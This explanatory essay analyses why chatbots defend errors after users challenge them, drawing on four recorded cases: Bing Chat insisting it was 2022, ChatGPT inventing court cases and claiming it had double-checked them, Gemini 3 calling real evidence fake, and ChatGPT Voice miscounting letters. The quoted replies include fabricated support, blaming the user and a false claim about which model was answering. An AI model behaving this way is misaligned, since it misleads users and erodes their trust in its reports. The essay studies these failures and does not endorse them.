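# When chatbots defend their errors: bad motive, misplaced confidence or an effect of the character they play

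## What it means for a chatbot to defend an error

Chatbots sometimes stand by a false statement after a user tells them it is false. In February 2023 a user wrote to Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its search engine, "no today is 2023", and the chatbot answered, "I'm sorry, but today is not 2023. Today is 2022." The user posted screenshots on Reddit. Willison (2023) reprinted them in *Bing* and judged them genuine, mainly because they matched other users' reports.

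People have read replies like this one in two ways. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who said that mistakes should be expected from a preview. A forum post about the same chatbot is titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. In AI research, "misaligned" describes a system whose aims conflict with those of the people it serves. The two readings differ on whether such a reply reveals the system's aims or only its mistakes.

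A *defence of an error* is a reply that upholds a false statement after the user has challenged it. A *concession* is a reply that accepts the challenge and withdraws or changes the statement, whether or not the challenge was right. The wording of a reply is not enough to identify a defence of an error, because a chatbot can defend a true statement in the same words. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 2,310 scripted challenges to each of 14 language models. One model correctly answered that oxygen has atomic number 8 and, when challenged, replied that it had made no mistake. The same reply would have defended an error if the model had wrongly said that the year was 2022. Firmness is therefore not a fault in itself, and a chatbot that always conceded would be useless to a user who challenges a correct answer.

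### How a chat reply comes about

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how books, news articles, computer code and forum threads continue. Predicting well requires knowledge. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, for example, a model needs some grasp of multiplication. In post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. The model still works by continuing text. Software formats the conversation as a script in which the Assistant speaks next, and the model writes the Assistant's line one word or piece of a word at a time.

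That script usually begins with the *system prompt*, instructions from the operator that the user does not normally see, followed by all the user's messages and all the chatbot's earlier answers. So when a user writes "you are wrong", the model continues a text in which the Assistant has already made the false statement. In a plain chat, it has no separate record of how it reached that statement, so when it explains its reasons, it works them out afresh from the transcript.

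Alnasser and colleagues relied on this in designing their experiment. They collected one first answer from each model to each question, then attached different challenges to that same text, so that differences between the final replies came from the challenge. Chance also plays some part, since the software draws each word from the model's probabilities and the same conversation can end differently on another run. With the randomness set low, they ran 18 of the challenges five times each on three small models. The label for what happened to the claim (kept, softened, dropped or replaced) was 86 to 97 percent stable, depending on the model.

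A model's knowledge also ends at a *training cutoff*, the date after which it has no training data. According to Bing Chat's system prompt, which several users extracted and Willison reprinted, the chatbot's internal knowledge ended sometime in 2021, and it relied on web searches for anything later.

A case from January 2026 suggests that the training cutoff does not explain every chatbot error about recent events. Hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2024, answered that it had not happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT two days after the raid and got the right answer, because this time the system searched the web. The model had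 probably not been retrained in between. The Tow Center blames the automatic routing that controls when the system searches, and a user who reads only the reply has little chance of telling whether the system failed to search or the model lacks the information.

### The forms a defence takes

The simplest way for a chatbot to defend an error is to repeat it, as Bing Chat did in 2023 when it insisted that the year was 2022. A chatbot can also invent evidence. Later in the same conversation, Bing Chat offered to show the user proof that it was 2022, although no such proof could exist. In the best-known example, also from 2023, ChatGPT assured a lawyer that invented court cases were real. That example was probably also the most harmful, because the lawyer acted on the assurance.

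A chatbot can also explain contrary evidence away. When the user pointed out that his phone showed 2023, Bing Chat suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus quotes Wired's account of the Maduro test, in which ChatGPT blamed the supposed confusion on "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". ChatGPT said this in its first answer, before the user had objected to anything, so it does not count as a defence, but it suggests that a model can explain evidence away even when it has no earlier answer to defend.

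A chatbot goes further when it shifts from discussing the claim to blaming the user, as Bing Chat did when it wrote, "You have not been a good user".

In the remaining form, which is the easiest to miss, the chatbot apologises but upholds its claim. In an example from Alnasser and colleagues, a model had correctly dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989. Told that this did not seem correct, it agreed with the user, gave 1989 again and apologised for the error. Of the 32,340 replies in their data, 33 percent contained an explicit apology. These replies kept the original claim unchanged 59 percent of the time, not very different from the 68 percent for replies without an apology. Harsher challenges drew more apologies than mild ones (42 percent against 22.5 percent) without a matching rise in changed claims.

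About 96 percent of the first answers to the factual questions were correct, so on those questions the models were mostly standing by something true, and these figures are not rates of defending errors. They do show that an apology is poor evidence that a chatbot has changed its answer. Of the replies, 85 percent affirmed the user in some way and only 2.3 percent pushed back openly. Chatbots seem to normally stand by their answers politely and rarely scold the user as Bing Chat did, at least when they face a single scripted challenge without insults, whereas Bing Chat's user kept arguing for many turns.

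### Motive and competence

A distinction from AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want, is useful here because it separates a system's motives from its knowledge and ability. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls a system aligned with its operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. He gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for his employer because he thinks the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, since he was trying to get what his employer wanted. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the opposite case as a system working at cross purposes to humanity.

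If Bing Chat was trying to tell its user the date but had it wrong, it was in the same position as the man with the apples. This is a *competence failure*, an error that comes from missing knowledge, faulty reasoning or misplaced confidence. If it was trying to do something else, such as win the argument, the problem was its *motive*.

It is hard to tell what motive a chatbot has for defending an error. Christiano admits that it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI system. He argues that a system does not necessarily want whatever its training rewarded. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few would say that maximising it is what motivates them. Knowing whether training rewarded accurate answers or merely pleasing ones therefore does not establish a chatbot's motive.

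That leaves behaviour as the evidence of motive. "Motive" here means what a system's behaviour aims at, and implies nothing about feelings. It shows in what the system keeps bringing about when circumstances change. If a chatbot's behaviour aimed at never looking wrong, one would expect it to switch tactics as the evidence shifted, avoid questions where the user could catch it out, and concede gracefully whenever conceding made it look better. A chatbot that merely had the wrong date should drop the claim once it has the right one.

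A user gave Bing Chat the correct date several times, but it kept making the same claim. This rules out the simplest kind of ignorance, where the correct information is missing from the text. The error could still be a competence failure, because a system can receive the right information and give it too little weight.

The difference matters in practice, partly because the two problems need different remedies. Developers can address a competence failure by putting the current date in the system prompt, making searches run more reliably, or training the model to express doubt when appropriate. None of these changes would correct a bad motive. More knowledge makes a better assistant, as Christiano notes, but not a more aligned one, and a chatbot bent on winning arguments would presumably use the extra knowledge to argue better.

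The reason a chatbot defends an error also affects how far users can trust its other answers. Someone who knows that a chatbot is weak on recent events can still rely on it for the boiling point of water. But if its behaviour aims at something other than informing the user, the problem is not limited to particular topics, and the answers the user cannot check deserve the least trust.

### Calibration, persona and sycophancy

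*Calibration* is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. A system is well calibrated at 90 percent confidence if about nine in ten of the answers it gives with that confidence are true, and overconfident if only six in ten are. A chatbot's "confidence" can mean the words of its reply or the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and the two can differ. Bing Chat wrote that it was "very confident" about 2022, but that wording alone is weak evidence of the probabilities the model assigned.

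A chatbot's *persona* is the character whose lines the model writes, shaped by its training, its instructions and the conversation so far. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the term more generally, as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's texts, such as traits, values and style. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, so predicting what they will write requires knowing both their persona and the situation.

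Marks and colleagues distinguish the character from the model that writes it. They think it makes sense to talk about the character's beliefs and goals, as we do with people in novels, but riskier to talk about the model that way. This complicates the question of motive, because the character could want to win an argument even if the model has no aim of its own beyond continuing the text.

The character is not entirely fixed either. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three openly available models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. The activity varied most along a line from roles close to the usual helpful Assistant, such as consultant and reviewer, to roles such as bard and ghost. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or with users who pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, tended to move it away from the Assistant end.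 The researchers studied drift between characters in general, so their results don't establish whether a dispute over a fact has the same effect.

*Sycophancy* is fitting answers to what the user seems to want, which includes giving up a correct answer when challenged. Alnasser and colleagues illustrate it with a model that names London as the capital of the United Kingdom, is told that this is completely false, apologises and changes its answer to Edinburgh. The result is the opposite of defending an error, but one system can do both. A model that apologises but keeps its false claim does a little of each, since it yields in tone but not in content. Training a model against either fault can also encourage the other. For example, a developer who teaches a model to hold firm against baseless objections risks teaching it to resist sound ones.

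### Weighing a reply as evidence

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for moving from an observation to an explanation of it. Take two rival explanations, M and C, and an observation D, and write P(D | M) for the probability of D if M is true. In its odds form the rule is:

P(M | D) / P(C | D) = [P(M) / P(C)] × [P(D | M) / P(D | C)]

The left side is the odds between the explanations after the observation, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other.

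Suppose a market trader gives a customer too little change, and the customer wonders whether he is a cheat or just careless. The customer starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the trader is a cheat, and considers only the direction of the error. If a cheat's wrong change is always short and a careless trader's is short about half the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.5, which is 2. The odds move to 1 to 10, so the probability that he is a cheat rises from about 5 percent to about 9, which is too low to justify an accusation. Five short changes in a row would double the odds five times, to 32 to 20, or about 62 percent. On these assumptions, a single error in the customer's favour would show that the trader is not a cheat.

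This multiplication only works if the errors are independent. If the trader has misremembered the price of one item, and the customer buys that item every day, five short changes are hardly stronger evidence than one. Replies within a single conversation aren't independent either, because each continues a text that contains the earlier ones, so ten defences in a row from Bing Chat count for far less than ten separate observations.

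The value of a chatbot's defence as evidence depends on how often the chatbot would have defended the error under each explanation. If a system with a bad motive and a system with misplaced confidence would both nearly always defend it, the likelihood ratio is close to one and the defence barely changes the odds between those two explanations. Rudeness adds evidence only if it is more likely under one explanation than another.

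There are four main explanations to compare. The first is a bad motive, where the chatbot's behaviour aims at something other than informing the user, such as appearing to be right. The second is misplaced confidence, where the system gives too much weight to its own answer and too little to the challenge. The third is that the model is writing the lines of a character who argues, because its training, the system prompt and the conversation so far have made such a character the likely one. The fourth is indifference to truth, where the system produces text that fits, regardless of whether it is true. These explanations can overlap, since a model might be playing an overconfident character.

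## Four recorded cases, from Bing Chat in 2023 to ChatGPT Voice in 2026

Choosing between these explanations requires details such as what the chatbot had already written, what information it could access and what the user did next. Short retellings tend to omit these details, but four well-known cases were recorded well enough to recover some of them. In three cases, a user published the exchange because it was funny or alarming, and in the fourth, a lawyer submitted it to a court. These cases don't show how often chatbots behave this way.

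### Bing Chat and the year 2022

Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 as a preview with a waiting list. The company said it ran on a new OpenAI model that was "more powerful than ChatGPT" (iClarified, *Microsoft Announces New AI-Powered Bing and Edge*, 2023). According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, the model was a custom version for search.

Five days after the launch, a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Bing Chat where Avatar was showing that day. It assumed he meant the 2009 film, so he explained that he meant the sequel, *Avatar: The Way of Water*. It replied that the sequel was not showing because it was not out yet, and gave the release date as 16 December 2022. When he asked for today's date, it correctly answered 12 February 2023.

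The conversation now contained two contradictory statements. When the user asked whether 2022 could be in the future if it was already 2023, the chatbot agreed that it could not. It then resolved the contradiction by apologising, calling the correct date a mistake and saying it had meant 12 February 2022, a date that appears nowhere earlier in the published exchange. It added that the user would have to wait about ten months for the film, which would have been correct if the year were 2022. The reply looks like a concession, but it retracted a true statement and upheld the false claim that the film had not come out.

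The user insisted that it was 2023, and Bing Chat told him to check the date on his device. When he reported that his phone showed 2023, the chatbot dismissed the result and blamed the phone's settings or a virus. He objected that the chatbot was new and therefore mistaken. It answered that it had been around since 2009, apparently counting from the search engine's launch, and that it had access to the web, the news, the calendar and the time.

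From here the chatbot's replies were mostly about the user. When he wrote "trust me on this one", it repeated the phrase back to him and added that he was wasting its time. When he asked why it sounded aggressive, it said that it sounded "assertive" and called him unreasonable and stubborn. He then offered to give it reasons to believe that the year was 2022, which was the chatbot's own claim. He presumably meant 2023. The chatbot still refused, saying that he had given it only reasons to doubt him.

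At the end, the user asked Bing Chat how he could help it believe him. It listed three options: admit that he was wrong and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". If he chose none of them, it would end the conversation itself. The software also displayed buttons with suggested replies, including an admission and apology. The published screenshots stop there, with neither side having conceded.

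Willison reprinted highlights of the exchange, so there may be gaps between the turns. The highlights do not show whether the chatbot ran a web search before it answered, so it is unclear where it got the film's supposed status or the correct date. Willison first thought the exchange looked like a prank. He came to believe it partly because of the similar reports by other users, but also because the poster's comment history looked like an ordinary Reddit user's and the technology writer Ben Thompson had seen many of the same patterns in his own long conversations with Bing.

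### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft offered an explanation on 15 February, three days after the conversation, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, which does not discuss the Avatar exchange or any other by name. Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or off its intended tone. The company suspected that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the messages it received. Microsoft added that such replies took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into them.

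Two days later, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that it was capping conversations at five turns (one question and one reply each) and users at 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, with the earlier messages cleared. Microsoft again said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and reported that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The following week, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* described the trouble as "a handful of cases", of a kind that internal testing would not typically find. According to Tom's Hardware, the company then raised the limits to six turns a conversation and 60 a day.

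The explanation only partly fits the Avatar conversation. Willison reprints or describes twelve messages from the user, and the chatbot switches to 2022 in its reply to the fourth. Some messages may be missing in between, but the conversation was probably not very long by then. Length more plausibly explains what happened afterwards, when the chatbot moved from the date to the user's character. The idea that the model mirrored the user's tone also fits only in part. It did copy one of his phrases, but in the reprinted messages he is never rude, and near the end he tells the chatbot that he has had good intentions towards it throughout. If the highlights are a fair guide, a five-turn limit would have cut off most of the quarrel but would not have prevented the false date.

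Microsoft also had some warning. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, points to a thread on a Microsoft community forum from 23 November 2022, a week before the release of ChatGPT. A user in India complained about rude replies from a new Bing chat mode. The chatbot had told the user, "You cannot feedback me anything", and had described itself as "perfect and superior". It also kept returning to a fictional battle between its creator and someone called Sophia. This is again one user's account, and Microsoft has since taken the forum down, although an archived copy survives. But the complaint predates the screenshots of February 2023, so the user could not have been imitating them, which makes the screenshots easier to believe. It also means that the arguing began before the version Microsoft launched in February.

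### ChatGPT and the invented court cases

The legal case, *Mata v. Avianca*, began when a metal serving cart struck a passenger, Roberto Mata, on the knee during a flight to New York. He sued the airline, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had brought it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled," the deadline.

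Much of what is known comes from Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of 22 June 2023. Castel had the history of Schwartz's prompts and questioned him at a hearing. Schwartz's firm subscribed to a research service that gave it limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT for legal research, but had heard of it and assumed that it was "like a super search engine".

Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline. ChatGPT described the law in general terms, said the answer depended on the country where the passenger sued, and then stated that a bankruptcy does pause the deadline, without citing any cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases". Each request presupposed that suitable cases existed, and ChatGPT responded by inventing some. It gave him summaries and excerpts but no full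 opinions.

The invented decision at the centre of the dispute was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly issued by a federal appeals court in 2019. It carried the names of three real judges, and its docket number and citation belong to other cases. The text begins with a claim over the death of George Varghese but continues with the complaint of Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. It also quotes several other decisions that do not exist. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and the clerk of the appeals court confirmed that the ruling was not authentic.

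Schwartz gave the court smartphone screenshots of ChatGPT defending the case, and Castel attached them to his ruling. Willison (2023) reproduces the wording in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. Schwartz asked whether Varghese was a real case, and ChatGPT said yes and repeated the citation. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for "the confusion earlier", although its previous answer in the screenshots had been a plain yes. It said it had double-checked and found that the case "does indeed exist", and that anyone could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. Schwartz then asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT answered that they were real and were in the same databases.

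ChatGPT had not double-checked anything and, as Willison points out, could not have done so. Its reply was therefore a second invention in support of the first, and arguably the more harmful one, because it described exactly the check a careful lawyer would want.

The exchange is milder than the one with Bing Chat. Schwartz asks questions and does not contradict the answers. He had looked for Varghese at some point and failed to find it, but in the screenshots he never tells ChatGPT this, and ChatGPT never blames him. His first question is hardly a challenge. The other two come closer, because he asks for a source and raises the possibility that the cases are fake.

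It is unclear when Schwartz asked these questions, because the screenshots are undated and he gave conflicting accounts. In an affidavit of 25 May 2023, he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content". Castel thought this strongly suggested that Schwartz had asked before at least one of the two filings that relied on the cases, on 1 March and 25 April. But in a declaration of 6 June, Schwartz said he had asked only after the court's order of 4 May, which threatened sanctions. He said he already suspected the case was not real, and the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT replied without regard for the truth. The chatbot misled him only if the first account is true. Castel counted the shifting explanations against him.

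The uncertainty affects what the case can show about harm more than what it can show about ChatGPT, whose words are the same on either account. It would still be useful to know what came earlier in the conversation. The chat in the screenshots is titled "Tolling Montreal Convention Statute", and Schwartz refers in it to "the other cases you provided", so ChatGPT had probably already produced the invented cases there and was continuing a text that presented them as real.

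On 27 May 2023 Willison asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a complete summary of the Varghese case. Sometimes it wrote a realistic fake, and sometimes it replied that it could not find any information about the case. The system could therefore give the better answer, at least by late May. Willison noted that ChatGPT might have behaved differently about three months earlier, when Schwartz did his research. Willison's prompt also differed from the one Schwartz used.

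ChatGPT never withdraws the cases in the screenshots. Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and the court also searched for them without success. In April Castel ordered Mata's side to produce them and received excerpts. On 25 May Schwartz acknowledged that ChatGPT had invented the cases. Castel found that Schwartz and a colleague had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

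### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The third case resembles the first, except that the chatbot eventually conceded. Google announced Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, had early access and tried the model the day before. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a long review of the model, quotes his post about what happened.

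Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the model insisted that the year was 2024 when Karpathy told it that it was 2025. He said it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". When he gave it articles and images from 2025, it accused him of faking them with generative AI. It also argued that real Wikipedia entries were synthetic and listed the "dead giveaways". When he showed it Google image search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of the same forgery.

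Gemini 3's defence was more elaborate than Bing Chat's. Bing Chat had to explain away only a user's word about his phone, while Gemini 3 produced a specific objection to each of several kinds of document. The objections were wrong, since the documents were real. But suspecting fakes was less absurd than blaming a virus that changes the year, because by 2025 people could generate convincing articles and pictures.

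Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. When he switched it on, the model searched the web and conceded at once. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) quotes the reply from his screenshot, which included "You were right about everything" and "My internal clock was wrong." The model apologised for "gaslighting" him and explained that its training data ended in 2024. It also reviewed the articles and images it had dismissed and accepted them.

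The explanation about the training data is plausible, but the model's own account is little evidence for it, since the model had just learned the date and could work out the rest from the conversation. Karpathy suspected that outdated instructions also played a part, because he thought he had received an earlier version with a "stale system prompt". Those instructions may have implied an earlier date, which would have given the model another reason to doubt him, but he did not establish whether they did.

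It is also unclear why the search convinced the model when the documents had not. Karpathy had already shown it material from a Google search, which it had rejected as fabricated. The live search results reached the model through the system it runs on, whereas the earlier evidence had come in messages from the person it was accusing of trickery. The live search may also have returned more material.

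Reports from other users suggest that a search does not always settle the matter. Alice Blair used Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about AI. The system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. But in its chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its reply, Gemini 3 treated that date as lying in the future and the newsletter as fiction. The reply contained ordinary editing suggestions and no hint of this. Another user, Williawa, said that Gemini treated the date as doubtful in a substantial fraction of their sessions in Cursor, a program for writing code, and sometimes treated web search results the same way. The review collected these informal reports from social media, so they show that other users had experiences similar to Karpathy's, but not how common such experiences were.

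The main exchange is fairly well documented. Karpathy described it himself, identified his own mistake with the search tool and published a screenshot of the concession. However, he condensed the argument that came before it and did not say how many turns it took. He presented the exchange as amusing, and his early impression of the model was positive overall.

### ChatGPT Voice and the letters in "seventeen"

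In the most recent case, the chatbot answered aloud. OpenAI introduced new voice models for ChatGPT, GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that they let users interrupt and pause naturally, and that they route queries to the company's strongest text models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*, when a question needs search, reasoning or longer work, GPT-Live can hand the task to another model and keep talking in the meantime, which OpenAI calls delegation. Three days before the incident, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) offered the same model to outside developers.

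The user was a content creator known as Husk. According to Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026), he asks ChatGPT each day to do something simple, such as timing a run or spelling "strawberry", and posts footage of it failing. By April 2026 his videos had more than 15 million likes on TikTok. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw one on a podcast and confirmed that the voice model could not start a timer, so at least some of the failures are real.

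On 13 September 2026 Husk posted a clip in which he asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". Landymore (2026) describes the exchange in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*. ChatGPT said three, but the answer is four. It also assured Husk that it was running on GPT-6, which it said was "pretty much" the smartest model there was. Then it offered to go through the word, spelled it out correctly letter by letter, and concluded, "Those are three e's."

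Husk told the chatbot that there were four, and it repeated that there were three. He pointed out, for about the fifth time by Landymore's count, that it had just spelled out four of them. "Alright", it said, and fell silent. Husk asked whether that meant it agreed. "No, it's still three", it answered. Landymore writes that the chatbot "snaps" and "sulks", but these are his descriptions of its voice. Its defence was almost entirely repetition. The only new evidence it offered was the spelling, which refuted its answer, and it did not accuse Husk of anything.

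An OpenAI employee replied to Husk online that ChatGPT Voice ran on GPT-Live-1, not GPT-6, so the chatbot's statement about its own model was also false. The employee said GPT-Live-1 was an older model that could delegate to more powerful ones but had not done so in this case. Husk asked why it would not delegate when a user pushed back and wanted the answer double-checked, and the employee called this a "good point". The reply suggests that the system did not reliably consult a stronger model when a user objected. The failure resembles the one in the Maduro test, where ChatGPT could have searched the web but did not. Nobody has shown how the stronger model would have answered.

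Husk had asked the voice model the same question before. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*, written around the July launch, describes an earlier video in which the model answered "two". So the wrong answer changed between conversations, even though ChatGPT stuck to "three" in the September one.

A video is a better record of what ChatGPT said than a retelling, but this one is a selected example. Husk looks for failures and posts the entertaining ones, and viewers cannot know how many attempts the clip took, or how often the voice model counted correctly or gave in at the first objection. The clip shows that the system can behave this way, and the employee's replies add a detail about how it works that no user could have learned from the conversation.

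### The four cases side by side

In the table, the right answer counts as within reach if it was already in the conversation or the system had a way to get it.

| Case | The error | Form of the defence | Was the right answer within reach? | What ended the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | The Avatar sequel was not out yet, and the year was 2022 | Withdrew the correct date, faulted the user's phone, then blamed the user and demanded an apology | Yes. The chatbot had given the correct date itself | Nothing on record. The screenshots stop at the ultimatum |
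| ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Invented court cases were real | Repeated the claim, claimed to have double-checked and named databases | Not by looking the case up. In later tests ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes said it could find nothing | No concession in the screenshots. The lawyers and the court found that the cases did not exist |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | The year was still 2024 | Called the evidence fake and accused the user of trickery | Yes, in the user's documents, but the search tool was off | The user switched on search, and the model conceded |
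| ChatGPT Voice, September 2026 | "Seventeen" has three e's | Repeated the claim after spelling the word correctly | Yes. The letters were in its own reply, and it could have consulted a stronger model | Nothing on record. Its last reported answer is still three |

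## The view that resistance shows a bad motive

Most of the case for a bad motive comes from Bing Chat. In February 2023 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected screenshots of its most hostile replies in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. One was the argument about the year. In another, Bing Chat told a user, "My rules are more important than not harming you". Hubinger was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI appeared to have done the fine-tuning, a part of post-training. Because Bing Chat reportedly ran on a more powerful model than ChatGPT, he also raised the "scary hypothesis" that "more agentic" failures, where a system seems to pursue its own goals, are harder to remove from more capable models.

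In the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Hubinger explained that he had picked examples where the chatbot was misaligned relative to what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. This is a weaker claim than the title, which sounds like it is about what Bing Chat was trying to do. A chatbot that gives the wrong year by mistake is also misaligned in Hubinger's sense, since Microsoft presumably wanted correct dates. The same chatbot could be aligned in Christiano's sense, which depends on what a system is trying to do. Hubinger can therefore be right about Bing Chat even if it had no bad motive.

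Others came closer to accusing Bing's chatbot of a bad motive. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, which describes itself as mostly speculative, calls the chatbot's character "extremely suspicious" and expresses doubt that Microsoft created that character on purpose.

### From the transcript to a motive

The strongest case for a bad motive in the argument about the year is roughly that an honest speaker corrects a mistake when the evidence comes in. Bing Chat had the evidence, but it withdrew a true statement, made up support for a false one and tried to make the user doubt his own senses. On this view, it must have been protecting something other than the truth.

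Honest people often fail to correct their mistakes, though. A man who is sure he locked the door may argue about it before he goes to look, and he isn't lying. One commenter on Hubinger's post thought that many people would have become defensive in the situations the screenshots show, and compared Bing Chat to a "normal-ish, but insecure human". Bing Chat also had weaker evidence than the user, who could look at his phone, while the chatbot had only his typed report of what it showed. This only partly excuses the chatbot, because it had given the correct date itself.

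Bing Chat's withdrawal of its statement about the date fits poorly with a wish never to look wrong. Once its claims about the film and the date contradicted each other, it had to admit a mistake about one of them to resolve the contradiction. It kept the claim about the film, which it had made first. A system that merely gave too much weight to its earliest answer would do the same.

The charge that Bing Chat attacked the user's trust in his senses is a little too strong, since the chatbot blamed his phone and later his attitude. It did make up support for its claim, saying it had access to the calendar and the time while giving the wrong year. But whether that was dishonest depends on what information the system had, which we can't tell from its words alone.

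The conclusion also assumes too quickly that a system that persists in an error is protecting something. A satnav will keep sending a driver towards a closed bridge, however often he turns round, simply because its map is old. Telling a motive from a fault of this kind requires seeing how the system behaves when circumstances change, and they change little in the Bing Chat transcript. The Gemini 3 exchange is more informative because the model conceded once Karpathy switched on the search tool. A system determined never to look wrong could have called the search results fake too, as the model had done with everything else he showed it.

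### Lying and gaslighting

Accusations of a bad motive often rely on words that already imply one, such as "lie". Philosophers traditionally define a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes to get someone else to believe it. Some drop the intention to deceive, because a witness can lie about something everyone saw with no hope of fooling anyone. It is harder to drop the requirement that the speaker believe the statement is false. A person who gives the wrong year because he has lost track of time is mistaken rather than lying, even if he keeps insisting he is right.

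A chat transcript can show that a statement is false, but not that the system represented it as false. Researchers can investigate that in other ways, such as asking the model about the same claim in a separate conversation. The closest thing to a lie in the four cases is probably ChatGPT's assurance to Schwartz that it had "double-checked" the Varghese case. If a colleague said this without having checked, we would call it a lie with some confidence, because people normally remember whether they have just looked something up. ChatGPT had no such memory. It was continuing a conversation in which an assistant had been asked for a source, and "I double-checked" is a common thing for an assistant to say next. The conversation contained no sign of a check, so the model could in principle have worked out that there hadn't been one, but the transcript doesn't show whether it did.

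Gaslighting is a more difficult case, because philosophers disagree about whether it requires an aim. Kate Abramson, whose *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting* (2014) set the terms of much of the later debate, treats it as emotional manipulation. On her account, the gaslighter must be trying, though not necessarily consciously, to make someone feel that her perceptions, memories or reactions are so groundless that she seems crazy. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting* (2022), drops the requirement that the gaslighter have an aim. He focuses instead on the victim's choice between rejecting what the gaslighter says and doubting her own basic competence to judge.

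Bing Chat's user faced something like that choice. To accept that it was 2022, he would have had to conclude that he did not know what year he was living in. The exchange therefore arguably counts as gaslighting on Kirk-Giannini's definition, whatever the chatbot's motive was. On Abramson's, it counts only if the chatbot was trying to undermine the user, which is the point in dispute. Calling the exchange gaslighting adds no evidence of a motive, because a motive is already part of Abramson's definition and is not required by Kirk-Giannini's.

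### What the court needed to find bad faith

Judge Castel faced a similar question about people in *Mata v. Avianca*. He had to decide whether lawyers who stood by false statements after others challenged them had acted in bad faith. Because the court had raised the question of sanctions itself, he could sanction them only if he found "subjective bad faith", which depends on what the lawyers knew and intended. An unreasonable mistake would not have been enough.

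The lawyers' persistence counted against them. Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca questioned the cases, or after the court ordered copies of them. The warnings also mattered, because a lawyer who keeps relying on a case after being told it does not exist can less plausibly claim ignorance. But Castel did not base his finding on persistence alone. He wrote that poor and sloppy research would merely have been unreasonable.

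In Schwartz's case, the central ground was *conscious avoidance*, which means being aware that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirming it. The law can treat this as equivalent to knowledge, but being negligent, foolish or mistaken is not enough. Schwartz had looked for Varghese and could not find it, and he did not say so in the April affidavit he drafted to accompany the excerpts.

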